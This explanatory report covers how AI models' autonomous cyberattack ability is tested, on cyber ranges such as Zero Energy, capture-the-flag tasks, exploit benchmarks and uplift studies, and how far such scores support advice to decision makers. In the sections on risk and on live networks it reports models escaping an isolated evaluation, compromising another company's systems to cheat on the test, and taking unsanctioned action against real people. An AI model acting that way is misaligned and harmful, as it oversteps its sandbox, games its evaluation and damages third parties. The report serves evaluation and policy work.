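# Testing the autonomous cyberattack capability of AI systems and advising decision makers on the results

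## Background: from a test result to a decision

An autonomous cyberattack is a break-in to a computer system that an AI model plans and carries out with no human direction once it has started. AI developers, government institutes and private contractors test whether models can do this, and ministers, security officials and company boards act on what they hear about the results. For example, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. In a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".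 This advice was addressed to every organisation in the country, but the test covered only two models and one simulated network. Getting from the test result to the advice takes several steps of reasoning, and most of them need evidence that the test did not produce.

### How an agent attacks a system on its own

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that acts over many steps by using tools such as a command line. To make a model into an agent, engineers surround it with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. In an attack, the agent uses this loop to examine the machines it can reach, guess at a weakness, test it, and try something else when the attempt fails.

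A person still chooses the goal, the tools and the place to start. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, OpenAI wrote that the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step" if it has the right tools and access. AISI did not use Zero Energy to measure uplift, which is how much better a human attacker performs with the model's help.

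How far an agent gets depends partly on its token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, and therefore the computing cost. A token is a word or part of a word. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a budget of 2.5 million tokens for short, self-contained tasks. This low cap lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what the newest ones can do. Without the cap, those models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its measure. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt an attack of many steps. AISI found that the performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. It is therefore hard to interpret a score without knowing the token budget.

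The two ranges that AISI described in May began after "initial access", the security term for an attacker's first foothold inside a target network. Success on them therefore did not show whether the same agent could have got in from outside.

Developers use safeguards such as refusals, filters and account monitoring to restrict what the public can do with a model. New Zealand's NCSC notes in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* that these safeguards can make it harder to turn a flaw into a working attack. Testers who want to know what a model can do, rather than what the product allows, often switch the safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy. Safeguards offer little protection when a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters and anyone can run it unmonitored. Haigh, citing AISI's reporting, put open-weight releases four to six months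 behind the most advanced models.

### Why laboratories and governments test for it

Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that hacking has become an early concern among the dangerous uses of AI because it takes place entirely on computers. An agent that can write code and reach a network already has most of what an intrusion requires, whereas someone making a poison or a bomb still needs materials and a workshop, whatever a model tells them. AI training also favours skills that a machine can easily check, such as coding.

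Defenders want the same skill so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots of advanced AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems. Withholding such a model therefore keeps it from defenders, but releasing it freely also gives it to attackers. Developers and officials test a model to find out whether it is capable enough to pose this dilemma.

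The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of the body that became AISI, gave two reasons for not leaving all of this testing to developers. It said that developers had no common standard of quality or consistency, and that only governments could run tests touching national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The national security claim now looks too broad for cyber operations, where private firms run demanding attack tests. It is stronger for tests that depend on knowing how hostile states operate.

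### Capability, operational threat and risk

News coverage of these tests tends to confuse capability, operational threat and risk. Capability is what a system can do under stated test conditions. Operational threat is a capability held by an actor with the access, means and intent to use it against real targets. Risk combines the likelihood of harm over a stated period with the size of that harm.

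Suppose a developer trains a better version of an AI model, and in a sealed laboratory the new version breaks into a test network that the old one could not. The model's capability has risen. A gang that extorts hospitals by locking their files cannot use the new version, so the threat has not changed. A hospital's risk also stays the same as long as the laboratory stays sealed.

Suppose instead that the gang gets hold of an existing model and uses it in place of the freelance hackers it used to hire. The model is no more capable than before, but the threat has grown because a hostile group can now use it. The hospital's risk still may not change. If the gang can negotiate and launder only ten ransoms a year, it will attack ten hospitals a year with or without the model.

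Or suppose that the hospital stops testing its backups. An attack that would have caused two days of cancelled appointments would now cause two months of them. The risk has risen even though the model and the gang have not changed.

Testers assume that the laboratory is sealed, but it may not be. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. In this case the models themselves were the actor. It is debatable whether "intent" is the right word for a model pursuing a test score, but the damage to Hugging Face was the same either way.

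Musheno uses a metaphor to explain why the same capability can pose very different threats. A gate marks the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and a ladder represents the expertise, money, infrastructure and access that the actor already has. AI adds rungs to the ladder. A novice may remain far below the gate even with the model's help, while a criminal organisation that lacked only one rung reaches it. On this view, a test should compare the model with the tools the actor already had, and establish which obstacle the model removes, for whom, and which obstacles remain.

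### The chain from test to advice

The reasoning starts with a test run and moves to a score, a capability claim, a threat claim, a risk estimate and finally advice. Each step adds an assumption.

A test run is one attempt by one model under one set-up. When evaluators turn runs into a score, they assume that they counted only real successes and made enough attempts under the same conditions for the success rate to be meaningful. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, recommends repeating every evaluation because AI systems perform inconsistently.

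A capability claim adds the assumption that the tasks represent a wider class of work. AISI prefers to state the conditions in the claim. For example, it gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an estimated success rate of 80% on tasks that a human expert could finish in 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to AISI's own set-up, a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each task, and tasks similar to those in its suite. Decision makers usually want something shorter. Irregular suggests fixing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and reporting the difficulty at which the model's success rate falls to that level. The company concedes that this discards information.

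Reducing test results to a single level can hide large differences between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, while Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved an Elite challenge. If a model's level is the hardest one at which it succeeds on at least 10% of challenges, both models are at Hard, even though Astra succeeded there more than twice as often. With a 20% threshold, Sol reaches no level and Astra is still at Hard. The same test can therefore support a report of no change or of a large one, depending on the threshold chosen beforehand.

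To make a threat claim, an analyst must also assume that somebody with a motive can get the model, run it competently and find targets that resemble the test network. Test scores don't measure any of this, which is why Irregular treats threat modelling, the study of who might attack what and how, as a separate branch of work. Several combinations of skills may be enough for one kind of attack. Irregular gives the example of a fully autonomous attack on a large corporate network. A model that can only write spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive emails tailored to their recipient, is irrelevant to that threat. It becomes much more relevant if it also has a basic ability to exploit flaws and move from machine to machine.

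Haigh's judgement after Zero Energy was a threat claim in this sense. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into a proportion of British organisations' networks unaided, given the standard of security the NCSC usually finds there. The NCSC's knowledge of that standard comes from outside the test. It sees many real networks, so it is well placed to make such a judgement, though a proportion could mean one network in fifty or one in two.

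A risk estimate requires assumptions about how often attackers will try, how often defenders will stop them, and what the damage would cost. Official statements often don't go as far as a risk estimate. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC expects attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale by 2028. NCSC assessments tie words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability, but this judgement doesn't estimate the size of the harm. A bank or a hospital that wants a risk estimate has to work out its own potential losses.

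An adviser also assumes that the recommended measure reduces the risk in question and justifies giving up whatever it displaces. Haigh told organisations, among other things, to reduce their exposure to the internet, monitor continuously and rehearse their response to incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he acknowledged none of this was new, only the urgency. So the test had little part in choosing the measures. For instance, it could not have shown that monitoring works against these models, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

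### Who does what

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have access to their models first, so they run the earliest tests and decide who else may run them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes testing Astra with automated benchmarks, some public and some private, and expert assessments. Developers also decide whether to sell the models they test, which is a good reason to want an outside assessment as well.

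The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* notes that AISI often tests models before their launch. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes security guidance. AISI says that it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and that bodies such as the NCSC advise businesses.

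In practice, testing and advising overlap. AISI urged immediate investment in security in its account of the trend, and the NCSC helped review the security design of Zero Energy before advising the country on the result. This is a sensible use of expertise, but it means that AISI's finding and the NCSC's warning are not independent confirmations of the same thing.

The nearest American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Musheno recommends that the Center lead work with other agencies on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, and AISI checks the trend in its own figures against METR's. Irregular, a specialist contractor, runs test suites on new models,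 and SpecterOps, an American specialist contractor, helped AISI build Zero Energy.

### Decisions that rest on the evidence

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Question that needs an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | AI developer | With safeguards on, could users or the model itself do serious harm before the developer could stop it? |
| Restricting access | AI developer | Which users would strengthen defences, and can the developer keep the model from everyone else? |
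| Warning the public | Government or security agency | Has the danger to ordinary organisations changed enough that they should act differently now? |
| Setting a security budget | Company board | How much expected loss would further spending prevent in this organisation? |
| Setting patching deadlines | Head of security, sometimes a regulator | How soon after a flaw becomes known could attackers exploit it on these systems? |

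Developers sometimes have to act before testing is complete. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary results for Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level on its own scale of cyber capability. Days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra after it "reached critical hacking abilities" in testing. OpenAI did later classify the model as Critical, but when the article appeared, the company had said only that it could not rule that level out. That doubt was enough to justify a delay, because a developer that waits for certainty may take precautions too late. The same article reported that OpenAI was restricting access to a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted defenders, many of whom had complained that ordinary models refused their requests.

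Ministers have used the evidence to address both developers and businesses. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told developers in October 2026 not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government cited AISI as its source of independent assessment and asked firms to plan for capabilities to rise rapidly over the next year. Such a warning can rest on a fairly rough judgement, because planning for the wrong year harms a firm much less than not planning at all.

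Decisions about budgets and deadlines need more local evidence. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment, but a board still has to know which of its own systems are old, what depends on them and how long the organisation could work without them. Haigh advised patching vulnerabilities within hours, not days. The relevant evidence for that decision is how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public and how likely a hurried patch is to break something, and timing an agent's progress through an artificial network measures neither.

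## Choosing a test that answers the question

To find out whether a model can break into a company network, an evaluator might ask it exam questions about networks, set it hacking puzzles, or give it a simulated company to attack. Each test produces a percentage, and the percentages look much the same in a summary for ministers. Whether a test answers the question depends on its construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures the ability it is named after. A spelling test has low construct validity as a test of writing, however carefully the teacher marks it, because some people spell well and write badly. Cyber tests often have a similar weakness, because a name such as "network attack" covers far more than the tasks in the test.

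Evaluators use seven main kinds of test. The table lists them roughly from least to most realistic.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Recall of facts about security | Any ability to act on them | Whether a model needs further testing |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Skill at single, self-contained puzzles | Choosing targets and linking steps together | Whether a new model has improved, and at what |
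| Exploit-development benchmarks | Turning a software flaw into a working attack | Reaching the flawed software inside a real network | How quickly to patch |
| Undefended ranges | Linking many steps across a weak simulated network | Strong controls and active defenders | Whether to warn poorly protected organisations |
| Hardened ranges | Linking many steps against strong controls | People who notice and respond | Whether to restrict access to a model |
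| Live networks with human comparison | Flaws found in working systems, set against what professionals find | Defenders who do not know about the test | Whether to use agents for an organisation's own security testing |
| Uplift studies | How much better people perform with a model than without it | What the model can do alone | Which users a developer should vet |

Realistic tests take more work. Software can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in minutes, whereas AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It makes sense to start with quick tests and build realistic ones only for the models that pass.

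### Knowledge questions and capture-the-flag tasks

In 2024 AISI described question-and-answer testing as a common way to assess a model quickly. Evaluators prompt the model with hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a well-known set published that year by Li, Pan and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, 1,987 of them about cybersecurity, and is intended as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model that fails such questions probably can't run an attack, so a low score can save an evaluator from having to build a harder test. A high score doesn't show that a model can run an attack, because it may know the relevant facts without being able to apply them.

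In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the model must solve a self-contained security puzzle to recover a hidden string of text. Scoring is simple because the string is either right or wrong. AISI's suite has 95 CTFs in four tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tiers correspond to human skill levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

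AISI's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview show how easy it is to misread such scores. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives success rates of about 95% on non-expert tasks, 85% on apprentice tasks, 93% on practitioner tasks and 73% on expert tasks. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower tiers and 50 million on the two upper ones, so the lower-tier and upper-tier scores are not directly comparable. That includes the apprentice and practitioner scores, which seem to show the model doing better on the harder tasks. Reports of the expert score also differ. Digital Watch, covering AISI's later evaluation of GPT-5.5, puts Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert tasks, and a reader should hesitate to rank two models whose scores are no further apart than these two figures for the same model.

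The expert tier did record a real change, since no model could solve any of its tasks before April 2025. CTFs are useful for comparing successive models on particular skills, but they can't establish whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Each puzzle has a built-in solution and a fixed boundary, so the model never has to decide which of two hundred machines to investigate, or notice that a password found on one machine opens another. A board that wants to know whether its own network would withstand an attack therefore needs other evidence.

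### Exploit-development benchmarks

An exploit is a program or series of commands that takes advantage of a flaw in software. In an exploit-development benchmark, evaluators give an agent flawed software, often with a description of the flaw, and check whether it can produce a working exploit. The flaws usually come from real products, which makes these benchmarks more realistic than puzzles. The benchmarks are also relevant to patching, because a vendor that publishes a fix reveals the flaw to everyone, and customers then need to install the fix before somebody writes an exploit.

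An influential early paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), reported that an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of one-day vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that its discoverer has disclosed but that some users have not yet patched. GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none of the set. Newspapers and policy papers widely repeated the 87% figure, often as a measure of how well AI could hack.

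The set contained 15 vulnerabilities, so 87% means 13 of them, and one more or one fewer would have moved the figure by almost seven percentage points. The researchers also counted a vulnerability as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. Of the individual attempts, 40% succeeded. When they withheld the descriptions, the agent exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7%. It still identified the right flaw in about a third of cases but usually could not exploit it. The 87% figure therefore measures the agent's ability to exploit flaws that somebody else had found, while the 7% figure measures its ability to both find and exploit them.

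The security engineer Chris Rohlf raised a further objection in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He found that working exploits for most of the flaws were already public. Because the agent could search the web, it may have been assembling other people's exploits instead of developing its own. Fang and his colleagues had withheld their prompts, so outsiders could not easily check. They noted that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them, but the agent may still have found exploits for them online.

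Rohlf's objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 could develop exploits. It is weaker against the practical worry, because criminals can search the web too, and an organisation with an unpatched flaw loses as much to a copied exploit as to an original one. The study had reasonable construct validity for the narrow question of whether an agent, given a description and a web connection, could assemble a working attack on a small sample of mostly open-source software. It had little for the question of whether AI could find its own way into systems. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the figure is now only of historical interest.

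Public solutions are still a problem when testing models newer than GPT-4. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of this kind. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian technology site, compares that score with 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder benchmark called ExploitGym. The model's training data may have included write-ups of the older flaws, or the newer flaws may simply be harder, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right. For a head of security setting patching deadlines, the 39% is more useful than the 100%, because an organisation's unpatched flaws are mostly recent ones.

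### Undefended ranges: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine separate skills into a complete attack. AISI describes its early ranges as simulated networks built as a chain of machines and vulnerabilities, where each step opens the way to the next. The first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from mapping a small company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

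In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Step counts let AISI see progress in models that never reach the end, but they are a poor measure of harm, because an intruder that stops at step 22 may already have the files it came for or may have nothing of value.

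AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery in places such as power plants and factories. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. The Decoder reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. Because the model never reached the industrial equipment, its failure is no evidence either way about whether it can attack such equipment.

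By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 in April. Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error, so the increase from two successes to three means little. The first completion of Cooling Tower matters more because it shows that a model can complete the task.

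AISI drew a suitably narrow conclusion from the April result. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes it as saying that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to them. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI's advice to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs fits this finding, because organisations that neglect these things resemble The Last Ones more than well-run ones do.

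AISI also saw that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and said it would build hardened and defended ones.

### A hardened range: Zero Energy

Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no planted route to compromise. An agent on The Last Ones followed a route the designers had built in, but on Zero Energy it had to find weaknesses the designers didn't know about, as an attacker on a real network must. The lack of a planned sequence of steps also makes failure harder to interpret, because AISI can't say what fraction of the attack an unsuccessful model completed.

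The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate "forests" in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, for its corporate, management, and research and development networks. Each forest has its own administrators, so control of one does not automatically bring control of the next. Help Net Security lists protections including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The abstract of AISI's technical report on the test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers worked out how attackers might approach it, and its security design as reviewed.

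The NCSC helped with that review and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites another outlet's summary. "No known attack path" therefore means that specialists looked at the design and did not see a way through. That is good evidence of quality, but weaker than having specialists attack the finished network and fail.

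Each agent began on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools. It could reach the network but had no login credentials for it. AISI gave it the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest, and no hints. As proof, the agent had to supply the password hash of the built-in Administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an intruder can sometimes use it in place of the password. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that only the correct hash counted as success.

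AISI tested three OpenAI models. It examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI launched it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed each attempt on The Last Ones in April. A bigger token budget therefore can't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra solved a harder range more reliably than Mythos Preview had solved an easier one.

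The models also worked in a way that surprised AISI and that it had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to the technical report, they formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. The earlier ranges had planted routes, and a designer who plants a route also decides roughly which skills the solver will need, so those ranges gave models less reason to do this kind of research.

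AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services, and the domain controllers that manage logins, directly from their starting machine. AISI had meant them to break into outward-facing machines first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models had unintentionally started from "a position of assumed compromise". Security professionals use this term for testing what an intruder could do after getting in. The models still had no login credentials. Diario TI adds that AISI's own checks had missed the fault.

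Because of the mistake, the test is good evidence that the models can get from a foothold inside a hardened network to control of its most sensitive part, but no evidence that they could have gained the foothold. The range was also no longer the network that the NCSC had helped to review, and nobody can tell from these runs how many would have succeeded against the intended design. That is true even though the fault arguably made the range more lifelike, since real companies misconfigure routers too. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

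**Other conditions also made the task easier.** Besides switching off the models' cyber safeguards, AISI gave the range no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. On a real network, such a team would have had a long time to notice an agent that worked for 15 or 42 hours. AISI also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well on its simulated machines. One was Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets from the rest of the system, so credentials may have been easier to steal than on a network that uses it. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November.

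Some of the test conditions made the attack harder than it would be on a real network, and others were simply different. AISI gave the models no internet access, so they could not look anything up. Attackers commonly rely on real users they can deceive and on the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a company, and the test network had neither. It was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins and much of their security. The result therefore applies most directly to an organisation that runs its own Windows network on site, and less directly to one that has moved to the cloud. Taken together, these differences don't make the test network generally easier or harder to attack than a real one.

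The goal was also narrow, since the models only had to obtain one administrator's password hash. AISI did not test whether they could find the company's valuable research, copy it out unnoticed, lock its files or stay in the network for months, though an administrator's credentials would make most of these things much easier.

Finally, AISI treats the result as a lower bound, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved performance. In the blog post that Engadget quotes, AISI said the novel behaviour it saw led it to believe that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had reported. A score of 12 out of 12 supports this in one respect, because a range that a model solves every time cannot measure how much harder a network the model could have managed. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy, and it expects to test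 models from other developers.

SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, sells similar ranges to other customers, and its product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, carries an endorsement from AISI. On 5 November 2026, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use OpenAI's cyber models in its clients' security testing. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra five days later. Nothing suggests that the partnership influenced the range or the scores, and AISI ran the tests itself. Still, SpecterOps now benefits when OpenAI's models look good at hacking, so it would be better if a company without that interest helped build the next version.

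Zero Energy is strong evidence for a developer deciding whether to restrict a model, because the developer must consider what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

### Real equipment and live networks

Simulated networks use software to imitate machines, but Booz Allen, an American government contractor, built a testbed from real industrial equipment at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the testbed represented a manufacturing plant and contained hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. The operators told the AI models which parts of the network were in scope but gave them no engineering documents. Between them, the models achieved all eight objectives that Booz Allen had set, and one took just over 16 minutes to move from the network's outer boundary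 into the zone that controls production. The test rules required a person to approve any action with a physical effect.

This partly answers the question Cooling Tower left open in April, because here the models did reach industrial equipment and operate it. However, they relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, which suggests that the plant had not been hardened very thoroughly. Firewalls and endpoint tools slowed the models or flagged their activity, and one controller at first rejected a command to stop, but the models often found another way. "All eight objectives" also counts only what the models managed to do, without indicating how often they could repeat it. A plant operator can reasonably conclude that changing default passwords is urgent, but the result does not estimate the chance that an attack on the operator's own plant would succeed.

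Testing on a live network removes doubts about whether the test environment is realistic, because nobody designed the network as a test. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. They recruited ten penetration testers, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the flaws, and compared their work with that of six existing agents and ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS is a new scaffold that divides a job among several agents and checks their findings before submitting them. The researchers scored participants on the technical difficulty and seriousness of the flaws they found.

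ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. The existing agents, some of which could use similar models, did worse than most of the professionals, so much of ARTEMIS's advantage over them came from its scaffold. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with the $60 an hour that the researchers gave for a professional.

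The comparison also showed how the agents and the professionals worked differently. The agents could pursue many leads at once, but they reported more false alarms than people did and struggled with anything that required a graphical interface. In one case, though, working from the command line helped ARTEMIS find a flaw in an outdated server whose page the professionals' web browsers refused to open. A security manager needs this sort of detail when deciding how to divide work between agents and staff, and an average success rate on a range would not have shown it.

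The test is limited evidence about attackers. The university's IT staff knew about it and allowed activity that they would normally have blocked. Participants had about ten hours each, far less than a typical professional engagement, and were asked to find and demonstrate flaws, not to continue an intrusion to the point of theft or damage. Ten people are also too few to represent a profession. The study is more useful for deciding whether to use agents in an organisation's own security testing than for forecasting attacks. Newer models have since overtaken the 2025 models its agents ran on, so the ranking is out of date, though the method may not be.

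Live tests remain rare partly because they can go wrong. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation its agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face during an evaluation that July. An evaluator who connects a capable agent to real systems must be confident of keeping it within the agreed boundary, and these incidents make that confidence harder to justify. AISI was probably right to run Zero Energy offline, even though doing so sacrificed some realism. One compromise is to test systems the evaluators own, as AISI did in July when its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform.

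### Uplift studies

The tests described so far measure what an agent does by itself. Many attackers would instead use a model as an assistant, and an uplift study measures how much the model helps them. In a well-designed study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ in skill from people who don't.

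Few cyber studies of this kind exist. *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes an early one, in which 62 Meta employees, about half of them security experts, attacked a practice machine for an hour without Meta's Llama 3 405B model and then for an hour with it. The novices completed 22% more stages with the model and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Every volunteer worked without the model first, so the novices' improvement may have come from practice. The model is now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

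Uplift studies show whom a model makes more dangerous, which matters to developers and governments. If the model turns novices into competent intruders but adds nothing for experts, identity checks on new users may be a sensible precaution. If it mainly helps experts, identity checks will let through some of the people it makes more dangerous, since many security experts have legitimate accounts. But recruiting volunteers and running them through a task takes weeks or months, and developers may have released another model by the time the results appear. AISI has published one faster method, which it calls a scalable approach to measuring how text-based models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

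Autonomous tests can stand in for uplift studies to a limited extent. On Zero Energy, the models received only an objective, which a novice could have typed. Anyone with the same model, without safeguards and with the same position inside the same network, would therefore have got the same result. That is a very large uplift for a novice, but the uplift for an expert is hard to say because AISI did not measure how long an expert would take alone or with the model.

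### Composite rankings

Busy readers often want a single ranking of models, and several organisations supply one. Booz Allen, which ran the factory test, publishes a composite index that combines the results of different tests into one number. The publisher of such an index has to decide how much weight to give each test.

Claude Mythos Preview's results from April show how much an index score depends on its weights. The model scored 73% on expert CTFs, 30% on The Last Ones and 0% on Cooling Tower, which gives it an index score of 34 with equal weights. A hypothetical rival that scored 40%, 33% and 30% would also get 34, although it could complete an attack on industrial equipment and Mythos Preview at that point could not. Mythos Preview leads by 44 to 36 if the publisher gives half the weight to CTFs, but the rival leads by 33 to 26 if half the weight goes to Cooling Tower. None of these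 weightings is wrong, but a water company and a software company should want different ones.

An index is useful for seeing roughly which models are among the most capable, and for spotting a newcomer that deserves a closer look. If the publisher keeps the tests and weights fixed, it can also show whether models are improving. It can't show whether a model crosses a particular danger threshold, because a high score on one test can offset total failure on another. It also can't show whether a given organisation is at risk, because the calculation includes nothing about the organisation.

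Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to governments and companies, so it benefits when readers find AI attacks alarming and see it as the authority on them. Its measurements may still be accurate, and commercial testers often have equipment and expertise that public bodies lack. But its commercial interest is a reason to ask for the separate scores, the weights, the token budgets and the state of the safeguards before relying on the ranking. A reader who has the separate scores usually doesn't need the index.

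## Checking whether the score is sound

A well-chosen test can still produce a misleading score. The evaluators may have given the agent too few attempts, stopped it too soon, or counted a success it got by cheating. It makes sense to check, in this order, the number of attempts, the number of different tasks, how the evaluators set up the agent, and how they scored success. Anyone with the raw counts can check the attempts and tasks, but checking the set-up and scoring requires records that usually only the evaluators have.

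### The number of attempts

An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Ten attempts give only an estimate of its underlying success rate, which is the rate evaluators would see if they could repeat the test thousands of times. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the underlying rate at least 95% of the time over many repeated tests.

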